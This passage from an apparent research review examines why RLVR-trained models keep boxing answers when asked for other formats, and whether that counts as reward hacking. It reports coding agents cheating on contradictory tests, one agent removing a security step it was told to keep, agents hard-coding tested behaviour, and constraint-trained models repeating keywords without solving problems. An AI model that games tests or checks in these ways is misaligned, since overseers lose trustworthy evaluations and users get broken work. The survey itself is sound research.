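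Zongye Lyu's *Same Answer, New Box* measures how large this effect can be in models released by other groups. Lyu compared base models, which have had no fine-tuning, with versions that the SimpleRL project had trained from them by RLVR. The comparison used three multiple-choice benchmarks outside the training domain: MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge. Lyu scored every output with extractors copied from public code, and then with one fixed extractor for both models.

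On a question about a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model ends with a boxed B. Both are right, but an extractor that reads only the box marks the first wrong. Over 500 ARC-Challenge questions, the gain from training was 30.6 points when measured with this extractor and 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. Lyu calls the 20.8-point difference the format gain. The format share is the format gain divided by the 30.6-point gain, or 68%.

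The fixed extractor looks for a letter in a box, then after phrases such as "the answer is", then on a line of its own, and finally after "option" or "choice". If it finds nothing, the response counts as wrong. It found answers in 87% of the base models' outputs and 88% of the trained models', so it didn't simply favor either group.

A format share means little when the reported gain is close to zero, or when the fixed extractor can't extract answers from one model's outputs. Lyu therefore pooled only comparisons that met two criteria. First, the lower end of the 95% interval for the reported gain had to be at least 2 points. Second, the fixed extractor had to extract answers from at least half of each model's outputs, with success rates no more than 20 points apart. Each comparison covers one pair of models, one benchmark, one prompt and one public extractor. Forty-six comparisons qualified,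 from four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models.

The average gain in these comparisons was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share was 82%, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%. It fell to 75% when Lyu included every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain. It was 79% when the prompt included an instruction to box the answer, because the base models then boxed more of their answers.

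Lyu also replaced the fixed extractor with language models. Two Claude models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answer or which model had written each response, and a third settled their disagreements. By their readings, the share was 77%. They found an answer that the fixed extractor had missed in roughly 10% of these responses, and such answers were more often correct for the trained models. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has checked the readings.

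The 82% figure rests mostly on three Qwen pairs, which account for 98.5% of the reported gain behind it, and on two extractors that read only the last box, which account for 89%. For an extractor that also reads letters in the text, the comparable figure was 56%. On the ARC-Challenge outputs described above, that extractor measured a gain of only 1.0 point, and another, which looks for a line beginning "Answer:", measured a loss of 1.8 points. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose which extractors to run on which benchmarks, so the 82% doesn't estimate how much of any published gain comes from format.

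Two pilots show that the results depend on the set-up. A different prompt lowered the share for one pair on MMLU to 31%, mainly because the base model often stated no answer. In a small pilot with Llama-3.1-8B, a supposedly neutral extractor created an effect of its own. Training moved answers away from the places that this fixed extractor reads, so measured accuracy fell by 19 points, although the trained model was no less accurate on the responses the extractor could read.

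On a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with the DAPO recipe, the format share was 2.1%, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating these outputs, Lyu had declared that a share under 40% would limit the main result to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Formatting had little room to improve because the 32B base model already boxed 99.2% of its answers when asked, compared with 42.2% for the smaller base models. Without that request, the trained model boxed only 14.8%.

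Scale may not explain the difference. The instructions in DAPO's own problem set specify a final line beginning "Answer:", so this training probably did little to reinforce boxed answers. The two models differ in base model, training recipe and size, so comparing them can't show which of these is responsible.

### Asking Qwen3 for "Answer:"

In a 2026 blog post, *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, Sang, Xu and colleagues report that Qwen3 models given the DAPO instruction scored far below their official results. They suspected that the models were boxing their answers whatever the prompt requested. To test this, they gave four sizes of Qwen3 the same problems with a request for a boxed answer, a request for an "Answer:" line, or no format request. They sampled 16 responses to each problem with thinking mode off.

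| Model | MATH-500, box requested | MATH-500, no request | MATH-500, "Answer:" requested | Correct in a box but missed, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 81.0 | 78.9 | 39.1 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.5 | 78.7 | 60.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3 | 82.3 | 52.9 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4 | 80.8 | 52.8 | 2.7 |

Asking for "Answer:" lowered MATH-500 scores by 20 to 42 points. Leaving out the format request lowered them by at most 2.1 points, which is consistent with a model that boxes its answers by default.

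The last column gives the share of "Answer:" responses that had the correct answer in a box, where the extractor didn't look. It covers MATH-500 and two sets of problems from AIME, a harder competition. These responses are the plainest cases of format override, but they account for only part of the fall. Across all three tests, Qwen3-4B scored 35.6% with the "Answer:" prompt and a weighted average of about 75% with the boxed prompt. Counting the misplaced answers as correct raises the "Answer:" score to 53.7%. For the 32B model, the same correction raises the score from 48.4% to 51.1%, compared with about 76% with the boxed prompt. Misplaced boxes therefore explain almost half of the gap for the smallest model and about a tenth for the largest.

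Sang and colleagues suggest that the "Answer:" instruction also made the models reason worse, which is possible, but they changed the scorer along with the prompt. They scored boxed answers with a program that recognizes equivalent expressions, and "Answer:" responses with one that requires an exact string match. A model that wrote 0.5 where the reference had 1/2 could lose credit even with its answer in the right place. Such mismatches can hardly explain the whole effect, because AIME answers are whole numbers and the 32B model still fell from 20.8% to 5.6% on the 2025 problems. Scoring both sets of responses with both programs would show how much each change contributed.

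The study also can't show where the preference for a box came from, because Qwen3's developers used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and Sang and colleagues had no version of the models from between the stages. The larger models put fewer correct answers in the wrong place, so they may be better at following an unfamiliar request, even though their total loss was not consistently smaller.

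### Rewarding the box alone

An earlier experiment suggested that format might account for much of the gain from RLVR. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a reward for giving any boxed answer, correct or not. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 13.8 points, nearly half the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

Rewards assigned at random favored no format, yet they produced a larger gain, 21.4 points. This casts doubt on the explanation that the model already knew the answers and only had to learn where to put them. In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to a bias in GRPO's limit on the size of updates, which can amplify behaviors already common in the model. One such behavior, writing out reasoning as program code without running it, rose from 65% of responses to over 90%. The spurious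 rewards often failed to help models from the Llama and OLMo families.

On MATH-500 and GSM8K, where the base and trained models both boxed nearly all of their readable answers, Lyu found almost no format gain with extractors that read only the box. If Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaved the same way under the prompts in *Spurious Rewards*, better extraction can't explain much of the 13.8 points.

### Format features inside the model

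A change in format should also show up in the model's internal activity. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's activity into separate features that people can often label. They trained a single autoencoder on both Qwen2.5-1.5B and its reinforcement learning checkpoints, so that each feature kept the same meaning throughout.

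The features that grew the most responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX mathematics and the breaks between steps. Features for the objects and units in a problem shrank. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 training steps.

Du and colleagues then added the amplified features directly to the untrained model's activity. This raised the share of responses with the rewarded answer format from 9.2% to 60.0%, and strict accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2%. A short period of reinforcement learning had raised the same figures to 53.3% and 17.5%. Lenient accuracy changed only modestly. Strengthening format features was therefore enough to reproduce the gain in strict accuracy, without further learning from correct answers.

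Another 2,000 training steps also modestly improved the answers themselves, raising lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy reached the same 40.8%, so the extractor was no longer missing correct answers. The models were small, however. Du and colleagues also didn't test a prompt that asked for a competing format, so their results show that training strengthens formatting, but not that it makes a model ignore such a request.

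### What a lenient extractor can't rescue

A lenient extractor is usually better for comparing mathematical ability, but the strict score is more accurate for someone who needed the answer after the hash marks. In seed 87 of the crossed experiment, a script that reads the text after the marks would have found no answer in 1,041 of 1,319 responses. Math-Verify could find many of those answers elsewhere in the responses, but that only helps users who replace the script.

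A lenient extractor can also hide a worse error. Chang and colleagues gave the competition problems to the seed-83 model trained on hash marks. In 67 of its 500 responses, it put the correct answer in a box and a wrong one after the hash marks, as in the response that derived −50 and then reported 50. The model before training gave three such responses, and the model trained on the boxed format gave two.

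On those problems, whether hash training appeared to help depended on the extractor. Over three seeds, with hash marks requested, strict accuracy changed by −1.2, +11.0 and +15.8 points, while accuracy under Math-Verify changed by −6.8, −11.0 and −8.2. The near-zero effect on grade-school problems therefore doesn't carry over to harder ones. In the 67 conflicting responses, an extractor that searches the whole response may accept the correct boxed answer, but a script that reads the hash marks would return a wrong number in the right format, which a format check would not catch.

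## The case that reinforcement learning narrows a model to one of its existing formats

The larger Qwen model that Chang and colleagues used already boxed some of its answers when asked for hash marks, so rewarding boxed answers may not have taught it anything new. Reinforcement learning may only have made one of the model's existing formats more common until the others mostly disappeared, a process we can call format collapse.

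If this explanation is right, a model should narrow to one format even when the verifier accepts several. To test that, researchers need to know which formats the model learned in pretraining, but the developers of models such as Qwen don't publish their pretraining data.

### Three traceable formats

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, got around this by pretraining models from scratch, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data combined general mathematical text with up to three sets of solved problems, each in a recognizable format. TinyGSM solves every problem with a Python function called `simple_math_problem`. OpenMathInstruct1 puts code between special tags and then boxes the result. OpenMathInstruct2 explains the solution in ordinary language and ends with a boxed result. Zhao and colleagues searched each response for the function name or the tags to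 see which set it resembled, and counted everything else as natural language.

They then trained the models on GSM8K questions with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm related to GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in any of the three formats and 0 otherwise. The scoring program ran the code if the output contained any, and otherwise read the answer from the text.

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sets started with a mixture of formats. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training questions), almost all of its responses became Python functions, and pass@1 rose fastest in the same period. Majority@64, the share of problems on which the most frequent of 64 answers is right, rose by about 5%, but best@64 fell slightly toward the end of training.

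Selecting one existing format could produce this pattern by itself. If a model solves more problems with Python functions than in prose, it can raise its average score by always writing functions, without getting better at either. Problems it could solve only in prose would then become harder to solve, even in 64 tries.

Selecting an existing format probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, though. The 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500 after reinforcement learning on grade-school questions. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4.5 classify the mistakes that training corrected in their larger models, most were misread questions or flawed reasoning. Switching formats may have prevented some of those mistakes, but it is unlikely to have prevented all of them.

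The narrowing also continued within a single format. Zhao and colleagues pretrained one model on TinyGSM alone, so it had only one solution format, but its functions still became more uniform during reinforcement learning. For example, the model had used two styles of quotation mark around the comment that restates the question, and it settled on one. Python accepts both, so the choice couldn't have affected whether the answer was correct.

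### Which format wins

It would be convenient if the most common format always won, or the most accurate one. Neither rule holds.

| Model size and solved problems in pretraining | Before reinforcement learning | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|
| 150M, TinyGSM and four passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% tagged code, 28% Python functions | Python functions |
| 150M, TinyGSM and eight passes over OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar shares, Python functions more accurate | Tagged code |
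| 1B, all three sets | Natural language rarest, Python functions most accurate | Natural language |

The first two models started with similar shares of each format, but opposite formats came to dominate. The second model also ended with lower accuracy than the first, and its accuracy fell further near the end, so Zhao and colleagues call it a failure of the training. In most of their runs, the most accurate format won. They suggest that the larger model moved to natural language because it had more capacity to solve problems that way, even though its Python functions were still more accurate when training began. If so, the winning format may be the one that improves fastest, which a developer can't identify from the starting model.

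A stronger KL penalty slowed the collapse in some runs. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.001, the 150-million-parameter model trained on all three sets still favored Python functions, but it kept some natural-language responses. Pass@1 ended at a similar level and best@64 stayed stable. Removing the penalty gave much the same result as 0.001. But when Zhao and colleagues switched from PPO to GRPO, the model converged on Python functions even at 0.01. They think this may be because their GRPO program adds the penalty to the training loss, while their PPO program subtracts it from the reward. Chang and colleagues and DeepSeek both used GRPO, so 0.01 may not be enough for a developer with a similar set-up.

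Zhao and colleagues also tried expert iteration, in which the model generates 64 solutions per question and is then fine-tuned on the correct ones. This caused only a mild shift toward one format, perhaps because every round of fine-tuning restarted from the original model. It also led to lower accuracy than PPO. A model pretrained on eight passes over TinyGSM scored below 45% after three rounds of expert iteration, compared with 60% after PPO.

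These results may not apply to format override, for two reasons. First, no prompt in the experiment asked for a format, so the results only cover what a model does without a format instruction. Second, the three formats are different ways of solving a problem, so some are more accurate than others. Putting the final answer in a box or after a pair of hash marks doesn't change the reasoning before it, so a verifier that read both would be unlikely to reward one more often.

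### The optimum under a KL penalty

Some narrowing follows from the mathematics of the objective. With a KL penalty of weight β, training tries to maximize

J(π) = E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

for each prompt, where R(y) is the reward for response y, π is the policy and π_ref is the reference model. The probabilities of all responses have to add up to 1, so we introduce a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

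R(y) − β · [log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1] − λ = 0

The terms β and λ are the same for every response. Solving for π(y) therefore gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its reference probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. For two responses a and b, Z cancels:

π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] · exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

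Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives a with probability 10% and b with probability 90%. Response a earns a reward of 1, and b earns partial credit of 0.5. At β = 0.1, this difference in reward multiplies the odds of a over b by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The odds rise from 1/9 to about 16.5, so the probability of a rises to about 94%.

| β | Factor in favor of a | Final probability of a |
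|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 15% |
| 0.228 | 9 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 94% |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10²¹ | Practically 100% |

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* to argue that the loss of variety is often a correct solution to the problem that developers set. The crossover in the second row comes from their condition for two responses to end up equally likely, which here is β = 0.5 / ln 9. The familiar response remains more likely above that value, and the better-rewarded one becomes more likely below it. Developers usually set β far below the crossover.

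A small format bonus does not necessarily have a small effect. With DeepSeek's penalty weight of 0.001, a bonus of a tenth of a point multiplies the probability of a response in the format, relative to one outside it, by exp(100) at the optimum, which is more than 10⁴³. If the two responses start out equally likely, the one outside the format essentially disappears. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and DeepSeek also kept updating its reference model, so 10⁴³ is not a forecast of the actual effect.

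The formula also implies that a format with zero probability under the reference model has zero probability at the optimum, whatever its reward. Sampling imposes a similar limit in practice, because a response has to appear in a rollout before it can be rewarded. In a run of 25,600 rollouts, like those of Chang and colleagues, a format used in 1% of responses would appear about 256 times, which is probably enough for training to reinforce it. A format used in one response in a million would most likely never appear. "Existing format" should therefore include formats that a model uses only rarely.

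### When two formats earn the same reward

If R(a) and R(b) are equal, the exponential factor is 1 and β drops out, so the two responses keep the ratio they had in the reference model. A model that starts with nine boxed answers for every answer after hash marks would still have that ratio at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues also count this as a form of collapse, because a correct response that starts out rare stays rare. Lowering β doesn't prevent this, and neither does replacing the usual KL penalty with its reverse, in which the policy and the reference model swap places.

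But an optimum that preserves ratios can't explain what happened in *Echo Chamber*. A format covers many responses, some right and some wrong. With a reward of 1 or 0 and a small β, the wrong responses vanish from the optimum, and each format's share on a given problem becomes proportional to its starting share times its accuracy. If a model started with 62% tagged code and 28% Python functions, and the functions were right three times as often, their share of the two formats' combined total would rise from 31% to about 58%. The functions would have to be right about 220 times as often to reach 99%, yet the actual models switched almost completely within one epoch.

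GX-Chen and colleagues found a similar discrepancy. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce either 1 or 2 at random and gave both numbers the same reward, as long as the answer was in the right XML format. Across several penalty weights and seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number. Most settled on 1, which was the more likely answer before training. The runs that settled on 2 reversed the original ranking of the two answers, which the optimum never does when rewards are equal.

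What is missing is an account of how the policy moves during training. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, supply one for an idealized learner that has a separate adjustable score for each outcome and follows the gradient of the expected reward. If pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and aᵢ is its reward minus the current average, then

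d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

An outcome that appears in more rollouts gets more updates, so its advantage is multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model gives a correct boxed answer 50% of the time, a correct unboxed answer 20% of the time and a wrong answer 30% of the time, and that the verifier accepts both formats. The average reward is 0.7, so both correct outcomes have an advantage of 0.3. But the boxed answer gets an update of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while the unboxed one gets only 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. This widens the boxed answer's lead, which gives it a larger share of the next update.

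Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable under this objective. In the example, though, the pull weakens as wrong answers disappear, because both advantages shrink toward zero. The amount of narrowing in a finite run should therefore depend on how long the model keeps making mistakes. A KL penalty pushes the model back toward the original ratio, but only weakly at a weight of 0.001, and Chang and colleagues used no KL penalty.

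Because of the feedback, sampling noise can also determine which of two almost equally common formats gets ahead, and that might be how some runs ended on 2. The bias in GRPO's update limit that *Spurious Rewards* described would also push the model toward whatever it already does most. None of this explains why the 1-billion-parameter model moved to its rarest format. The theory is better at predicting that a model will narrow than at predicting which format will remain.

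Narrowing is easier to explain when the extractor is strict, because the optimum on the training prompts gives almost no probability to answers outside the rewarded format. But this optimum is defined separately for each prompt, so format override requires the narrowing to spread from prompts that ask for a boxed answer to prompts that ask for hash marks.

### Formats, answers and responsiveness

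"Diversity" can mean three things that are easy to confuse. A model has format variety if it uses several formats when the prompt leaves the choice open. It has answer variety if the content of its responses differs between samples. It is responsive if its output changes when the prompt asks for something else.

A model could lose all variety in its default format and still follow every format instruction. It would box every answer by default and switch to hash marks whenever a user asked. A model that chose between the two formats at random, whatever the prompt requested, would have plenty of variety but would use the wrong format about half the time. A script that reads the text after the hash marks works only if the model uses them when asked, however varied its formats are otherwise.

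*Select and Improve* (2026) gives an example of a model that still adapts to its input even though its outputs are narrow. The experiments used models that had already learned more than one reasoning pattern and two kinds of small mathematical problems, evaluation and inversion. Reinforcement learning brought accuracy close to 100% whether evaluation problems made up 50%, 75% or 90% of the training mix. In each case, the share of forward-style reasoning closely matched the share of evaluation problems. Even at 90%, when most of the reasoning followed one pattern, the model was matching the pattern to the problem.

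A count of boxes during training is just as uninformative if every prompt asks for one.

Narrowing alone may also not be enough to cause format override. In the single-seed control, SmolLM2 was trained with no format condition in the reward. Its outputs may have narrowed, but the model did not favor its training format over the requested one.

### Where variety disappears

Reinforcement learning is usually the last of several training stages, and much of the variety in a model's outputs may be gone before it starts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage. The Think and Instruct versions went through supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and finally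 RLVR. The RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table shows the changes in this diversity as percentages of the base model's.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
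| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero (average) | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93 |

On average, reinforcement learning reduced diversity only a little by this measure, but some losses were large. On GSM8K, the Instruct version's reinforcement learning stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this loss to the reward concentrating probability on the dominant correct strategy.

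The 93% for RL-Zero could be consistent with *Echo Chamber*, where reinforcement learning on a base model eliminated most formats within an epoch. The 93% comes from a measure of meaning, which should treat two copies of a solution as nearly identical even if one ends in a box and the other in hash marks, so it could stay high while formats disappear. A separate measure, based on word sequences and more sensitive to form, fell on nearly all tasks during the RLVR stage in the Think and Instruct versions. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that this stage standardizes the surface of the text. That fits format collapse better than the averages in the table do, though the word-sequence measure doesn't identify formats either.

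Some of the lost variety was in incorrect responses. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 57% to 64% of the loss of variety remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On IFEval, the benchmark of checkable instructions, 83% remained, so responses that followed the instructions had become much more alike.

In the same models, answer diversity and responsiveness to instructions can also move in opposite directions. The Think version kept only 38% of the base model's diversity but scored 79% on IFEval, compared with 49% for RL-Zero.

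### What a format request does to the answer

Asking a model for a particular format can also change the content of its answer, even when the model complies. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, gave 44 models 31 prompts asking them to name a tree, a color, a cheese and so on. The models were told to reply with a single word in one condition and to put the word in JSON in another. Forty-three of them used JSON at least 90% of the time when asked.

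Parikh scored each answer by its surprisal, which measures in bits how unlikely the answer is given what the other models said. The average fell from 1.80 bits in plain chat to 1.58 in JSON. For the prompt "Pick a word", the most popular answer, "serendipity", rose from 41% of replies to 64%, and the number of distinct answers fell from 52 to 36. The most popular answer stayed the same in 28 of 31 categories, and in most categories JSON made it more common. But individual models could change their answers completely. Claude Fable 5 never chose "cerulean" as its color in chat but chose it every time in JSON.

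XML had a similar effect to JSON. YAML and CSV had no significant effect across the whole set of prompts, although, like the other data formats, they did concentrate the answers to "Pick a word". Plain square brackets made answers slightly more varied. Parikh favors training for tool use as the explanation, because models learn to deliver answers to software in JSON and XML. Without access to earlier versions of the models, the study can't separate the effect of this training from habits learned in pretraining.

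In these results, the models followed the format request and their answers became more similar to one another's. Each model still repeated itself about as often as before, with the number of distinct answers per sample falling only from 0.42 to 0.39. For format override, the results suggest that a format can be tied to particular content, much as hash marks became associated with plain whole numbers after training on GSM8K.

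### Narrow defaults and lost responsiveness

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured both a model's default and its responsiveness to instructions, though for values instead of formats. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each option expresses one end of a cultural dimension, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models toward one end and tested them at intervals. They measured the default with a neutral prompt, and what they call steerability with a prompt that described one end and told the model to answer accordingly.

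Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' default within a small fraction of the first epoch, after which they chose the trained side on nearly all new questions. Steerability was high for both sides at first but declined gradually as training continued. When steering failed, the models chose the trained side regardless of which side the prompt requested, as in format override. Dierking and colleagues saw both effects with DPO and with reinforcement learning from a preference model. Both methods reduced steerability more when the penalty for moving away from the base model was weaker.

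The two losses were also separable. Starting from Llama-3.1 checkpoints with almost no steerability left, Dierking and colleagues trained the model briefly to identify which option expressed a given view. Steerability on new questions rose to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained default. The identification prompts resembled the steering prompts, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. Still, it is a concrete case of a model with a narrow default that adapts when asked. (Whether obedience had been lost or only outweighed is a separate question.)

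A format may not behave like a value, because choosing the collectivist option requires the model to understand what collectivism implies, while writing four hash marks requires almost no interpretation. Dierking and colleagues also used a different training signal from RLVR, since they rewarded one side of a disagreement and did not use a verifier. Still, a researcher could easily adapt their design by training a model by RLVR with a boxed reward and testing each checkpoint twice, once with no format request and once with a request for hash marks. If narrowing causes format override, the model's default format should shift to the box before the model starts ignoring the request, and the runs with the largest shift should be the ones that later ignore it.

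## The case that it is reward hacking, and that rewarding obedience can be hacked too

A user who asks for an answer after hash marks wants the answer to be correct and to appear in that place. If every training prompt asks for a box, the reward doesn't measure whether the model would put the answer elsewhere on request. The reward-hacking explanation is that optimization sacrifices whatever the reward omits, in this case obedience.

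Some theory supports the general claim. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, summarize Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimizing a reward based on only some of the features people care about can make the outcome arbitrarily bad by their real standards. The result assumes that each further improvement in a feature is worth less than the last and requires giving up more of the other features.

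Formats don't obviously compete in this way. A model can box its answers when asked for a box and still use hash marks when asked for those, as the seed 85 model of Chang and colleagues did. The models that lost this ability in other runs could have earned their reward without losing it.

### Whether format override fits the definition

Skalse and colleagues define hacking for a pair of rewards, usually a proxy that training optimizes and the true reward that people care about. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected values of the two rewards under policy π. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

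J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because a robot that cleans only the attic scores higher on the proxy than one that cleans the other two rooms, but earns half the true reward.

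Suppose we replace the rooms with formats. Users ask equally often for a box, hash marks and JSON, and the proxy counts only boxed answers to requests for a box. This matches the case in which only the attic counts, so the pair is hackable. The seed 83 run is an actual example, since boxed training raised strict accuracy by 0.6 points when the prompt requested a box but lowered it by 21.3 points when the prompt requested hash marks. For a user who makes both requests equally often, the true reward would fall by about 10 points while the proxy rose slightly.

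This means less than it seems to, because nearly every imperfect proxy is hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all stochastic policies are allowed, two rewards that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. The definition also doesn't explain why a particular policy got worse.

Switching from a policy that follows every format request to one that always boxes its answers lowers the true reward but leaves the proxy reward unchanged, so that switch alone isn't hacking under the definition. Unlike the bad behavior in ordinary reward hacking, the disobedience in format override earns no reward itself, and it appears only on prompts that training never scored.

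In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider the earlier definition too restrictive about what makes a proxy safe. They start from a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior, and they define reward hacking as occurring when optimizing such a proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's level.

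Suppose half of the prompts request a box and half request hash marks. Before training, the model gives a correct answer in the requested format 90% of the time and never gives one in the other format. If the proxy counts correct boxed answers on every prompt, it averages 0.45, the true reward averages 0.9, and the correlation between them is about 0.3. After training, the model boxes every answer and is right 91% of the time. The proxy rises to 0.91 and the true reward falls to 0.455, so this counts as reward hacking.

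The result depends on including requests for hash marks in the true reward. If the developer cares only about prompts like those in training, the two rewards are identical and there is nothing to hack. The verifier judged every training response correctly, but the developer left out prompts that request hash marks.

Researchers who study coding agents disagree about whether to call such a failure reward hacking. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. In 12 runs, the agents could check their work with 222 tests, which ran on a demonstration page. In seven of those runs, the agent wrote some or all of the tested behavior directly into the page and left the corresponding part of the library unused or missing. All seven scored 221 or 222. Of the five runs with a working library, four scored 222 and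 one, in which the agent never ran the tests, scored 161. A near-perfect score therefore did not show whether the library worked. Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were honest and correct.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, use the term "reward hacking" more broadly. They give agents tests of individual features, then run hidden tests that combine those features, and treat the difference in pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. For the seed 87 model, the analogous gap between compliance with requests for a box and compliance with requests for hash marks is almost 79 points. The comparison is imperfect because the hidden tests in *SpecBench* add no requirement beyond the written specification, which the agent has from the start, whereas boxed training never mentioned hash marks.

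The runs of Feng and colleagues fit the term "reward hacking" better, because those policies earned reward for boxed answers to prompts that asked for hash marks. The basic case of format override is closer to over-optimization. This suggests changing the training prompts, since a developer who looks for suspicious high-reward rollouts will find none.

### Coding tests that contradict the specification

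Coding agents provide a clearer case of breaking an instruction to pass a check. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two coding benchmarks to contradict the written task, so that an agent could pass only by violating the specification. GPT-5 did so on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks where one test value was changed. On a set of shorter problems with contradictory tests, telling it to stop and explain any flawed test cut the rate from 92% to 1%. Later models still cheat often. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) report a rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench and describe an agent that removed a security step the task had told it to keep. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 cheated on 86% of a different set of impossible tasks, always by changing its solution rather than the test file. Across three models in that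 study, only 27% of cheating episodes included a clear explanation of the conflict. The SWE-bench rates are approximate because the benchmark's own edits broke some of the test files. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 tasks with a changed value and 66 of 348 with contradictory tests for this reason.

These agents face two incompatible demands, and they can pass the tests by violating the specification. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, successful cheating fell almost to zero. Format override involves no such conflict, because a model can satisfy a request for hash marks without giving up anything else. It also occurs when no test is visible. It therefore looks more like a habit from training than an attempt to pass a current check.

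### Rewarding the constraints in the prompt

If the reward omits obedience, the obvious fix is to add it. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) appended constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit or a required keyword, to ordinary requests. They then trained models with GRPO, rewarding them for each constraint a response met. We call the result a constraint-trained model (papers call the method IF-RLVR).

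To test it, they built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that don't appear in training. Constraint training raised the score of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench and from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval. The largest gain was on IFBench's constraints about individual words, from 7.0 to 48.1. Reinforcement learning also beat DPO when both used the same prompts and checks. So a model can learn to follow constraints it wasn't trained on.

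But the same training lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general response quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. In an extreme example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt posed a word problem about the price of flowers and also asked for at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and several keywords, one of them five times. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem.

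A fall in quality doesn't by itself prove reward hacking, because some constraints make even the best possible answer worse. For example, nobody can write a very good tiramisu recipe without repeating a word. Pyatkin and colleagues checked their benchmark by hand to remove prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but a difficult constraint can still lower the quality of the best answer.

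They tried to fix the reward by adding a second model that scores general quality. If a response met at least some constraints, it gained 1 point when its quality score was above a fixed threshold and lost 0.5 when it was not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, only 4.5 points above the starting model. About three quarters of the gain on new constraints was lost, although the runs may also have differed in length.

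### Higher satisfaction and worse answers

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) measured the two goals separately. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of IFBench prompts on which a response passes the checks. Response quality is a language model's 1-to-10 rating of how well the response answers the request.

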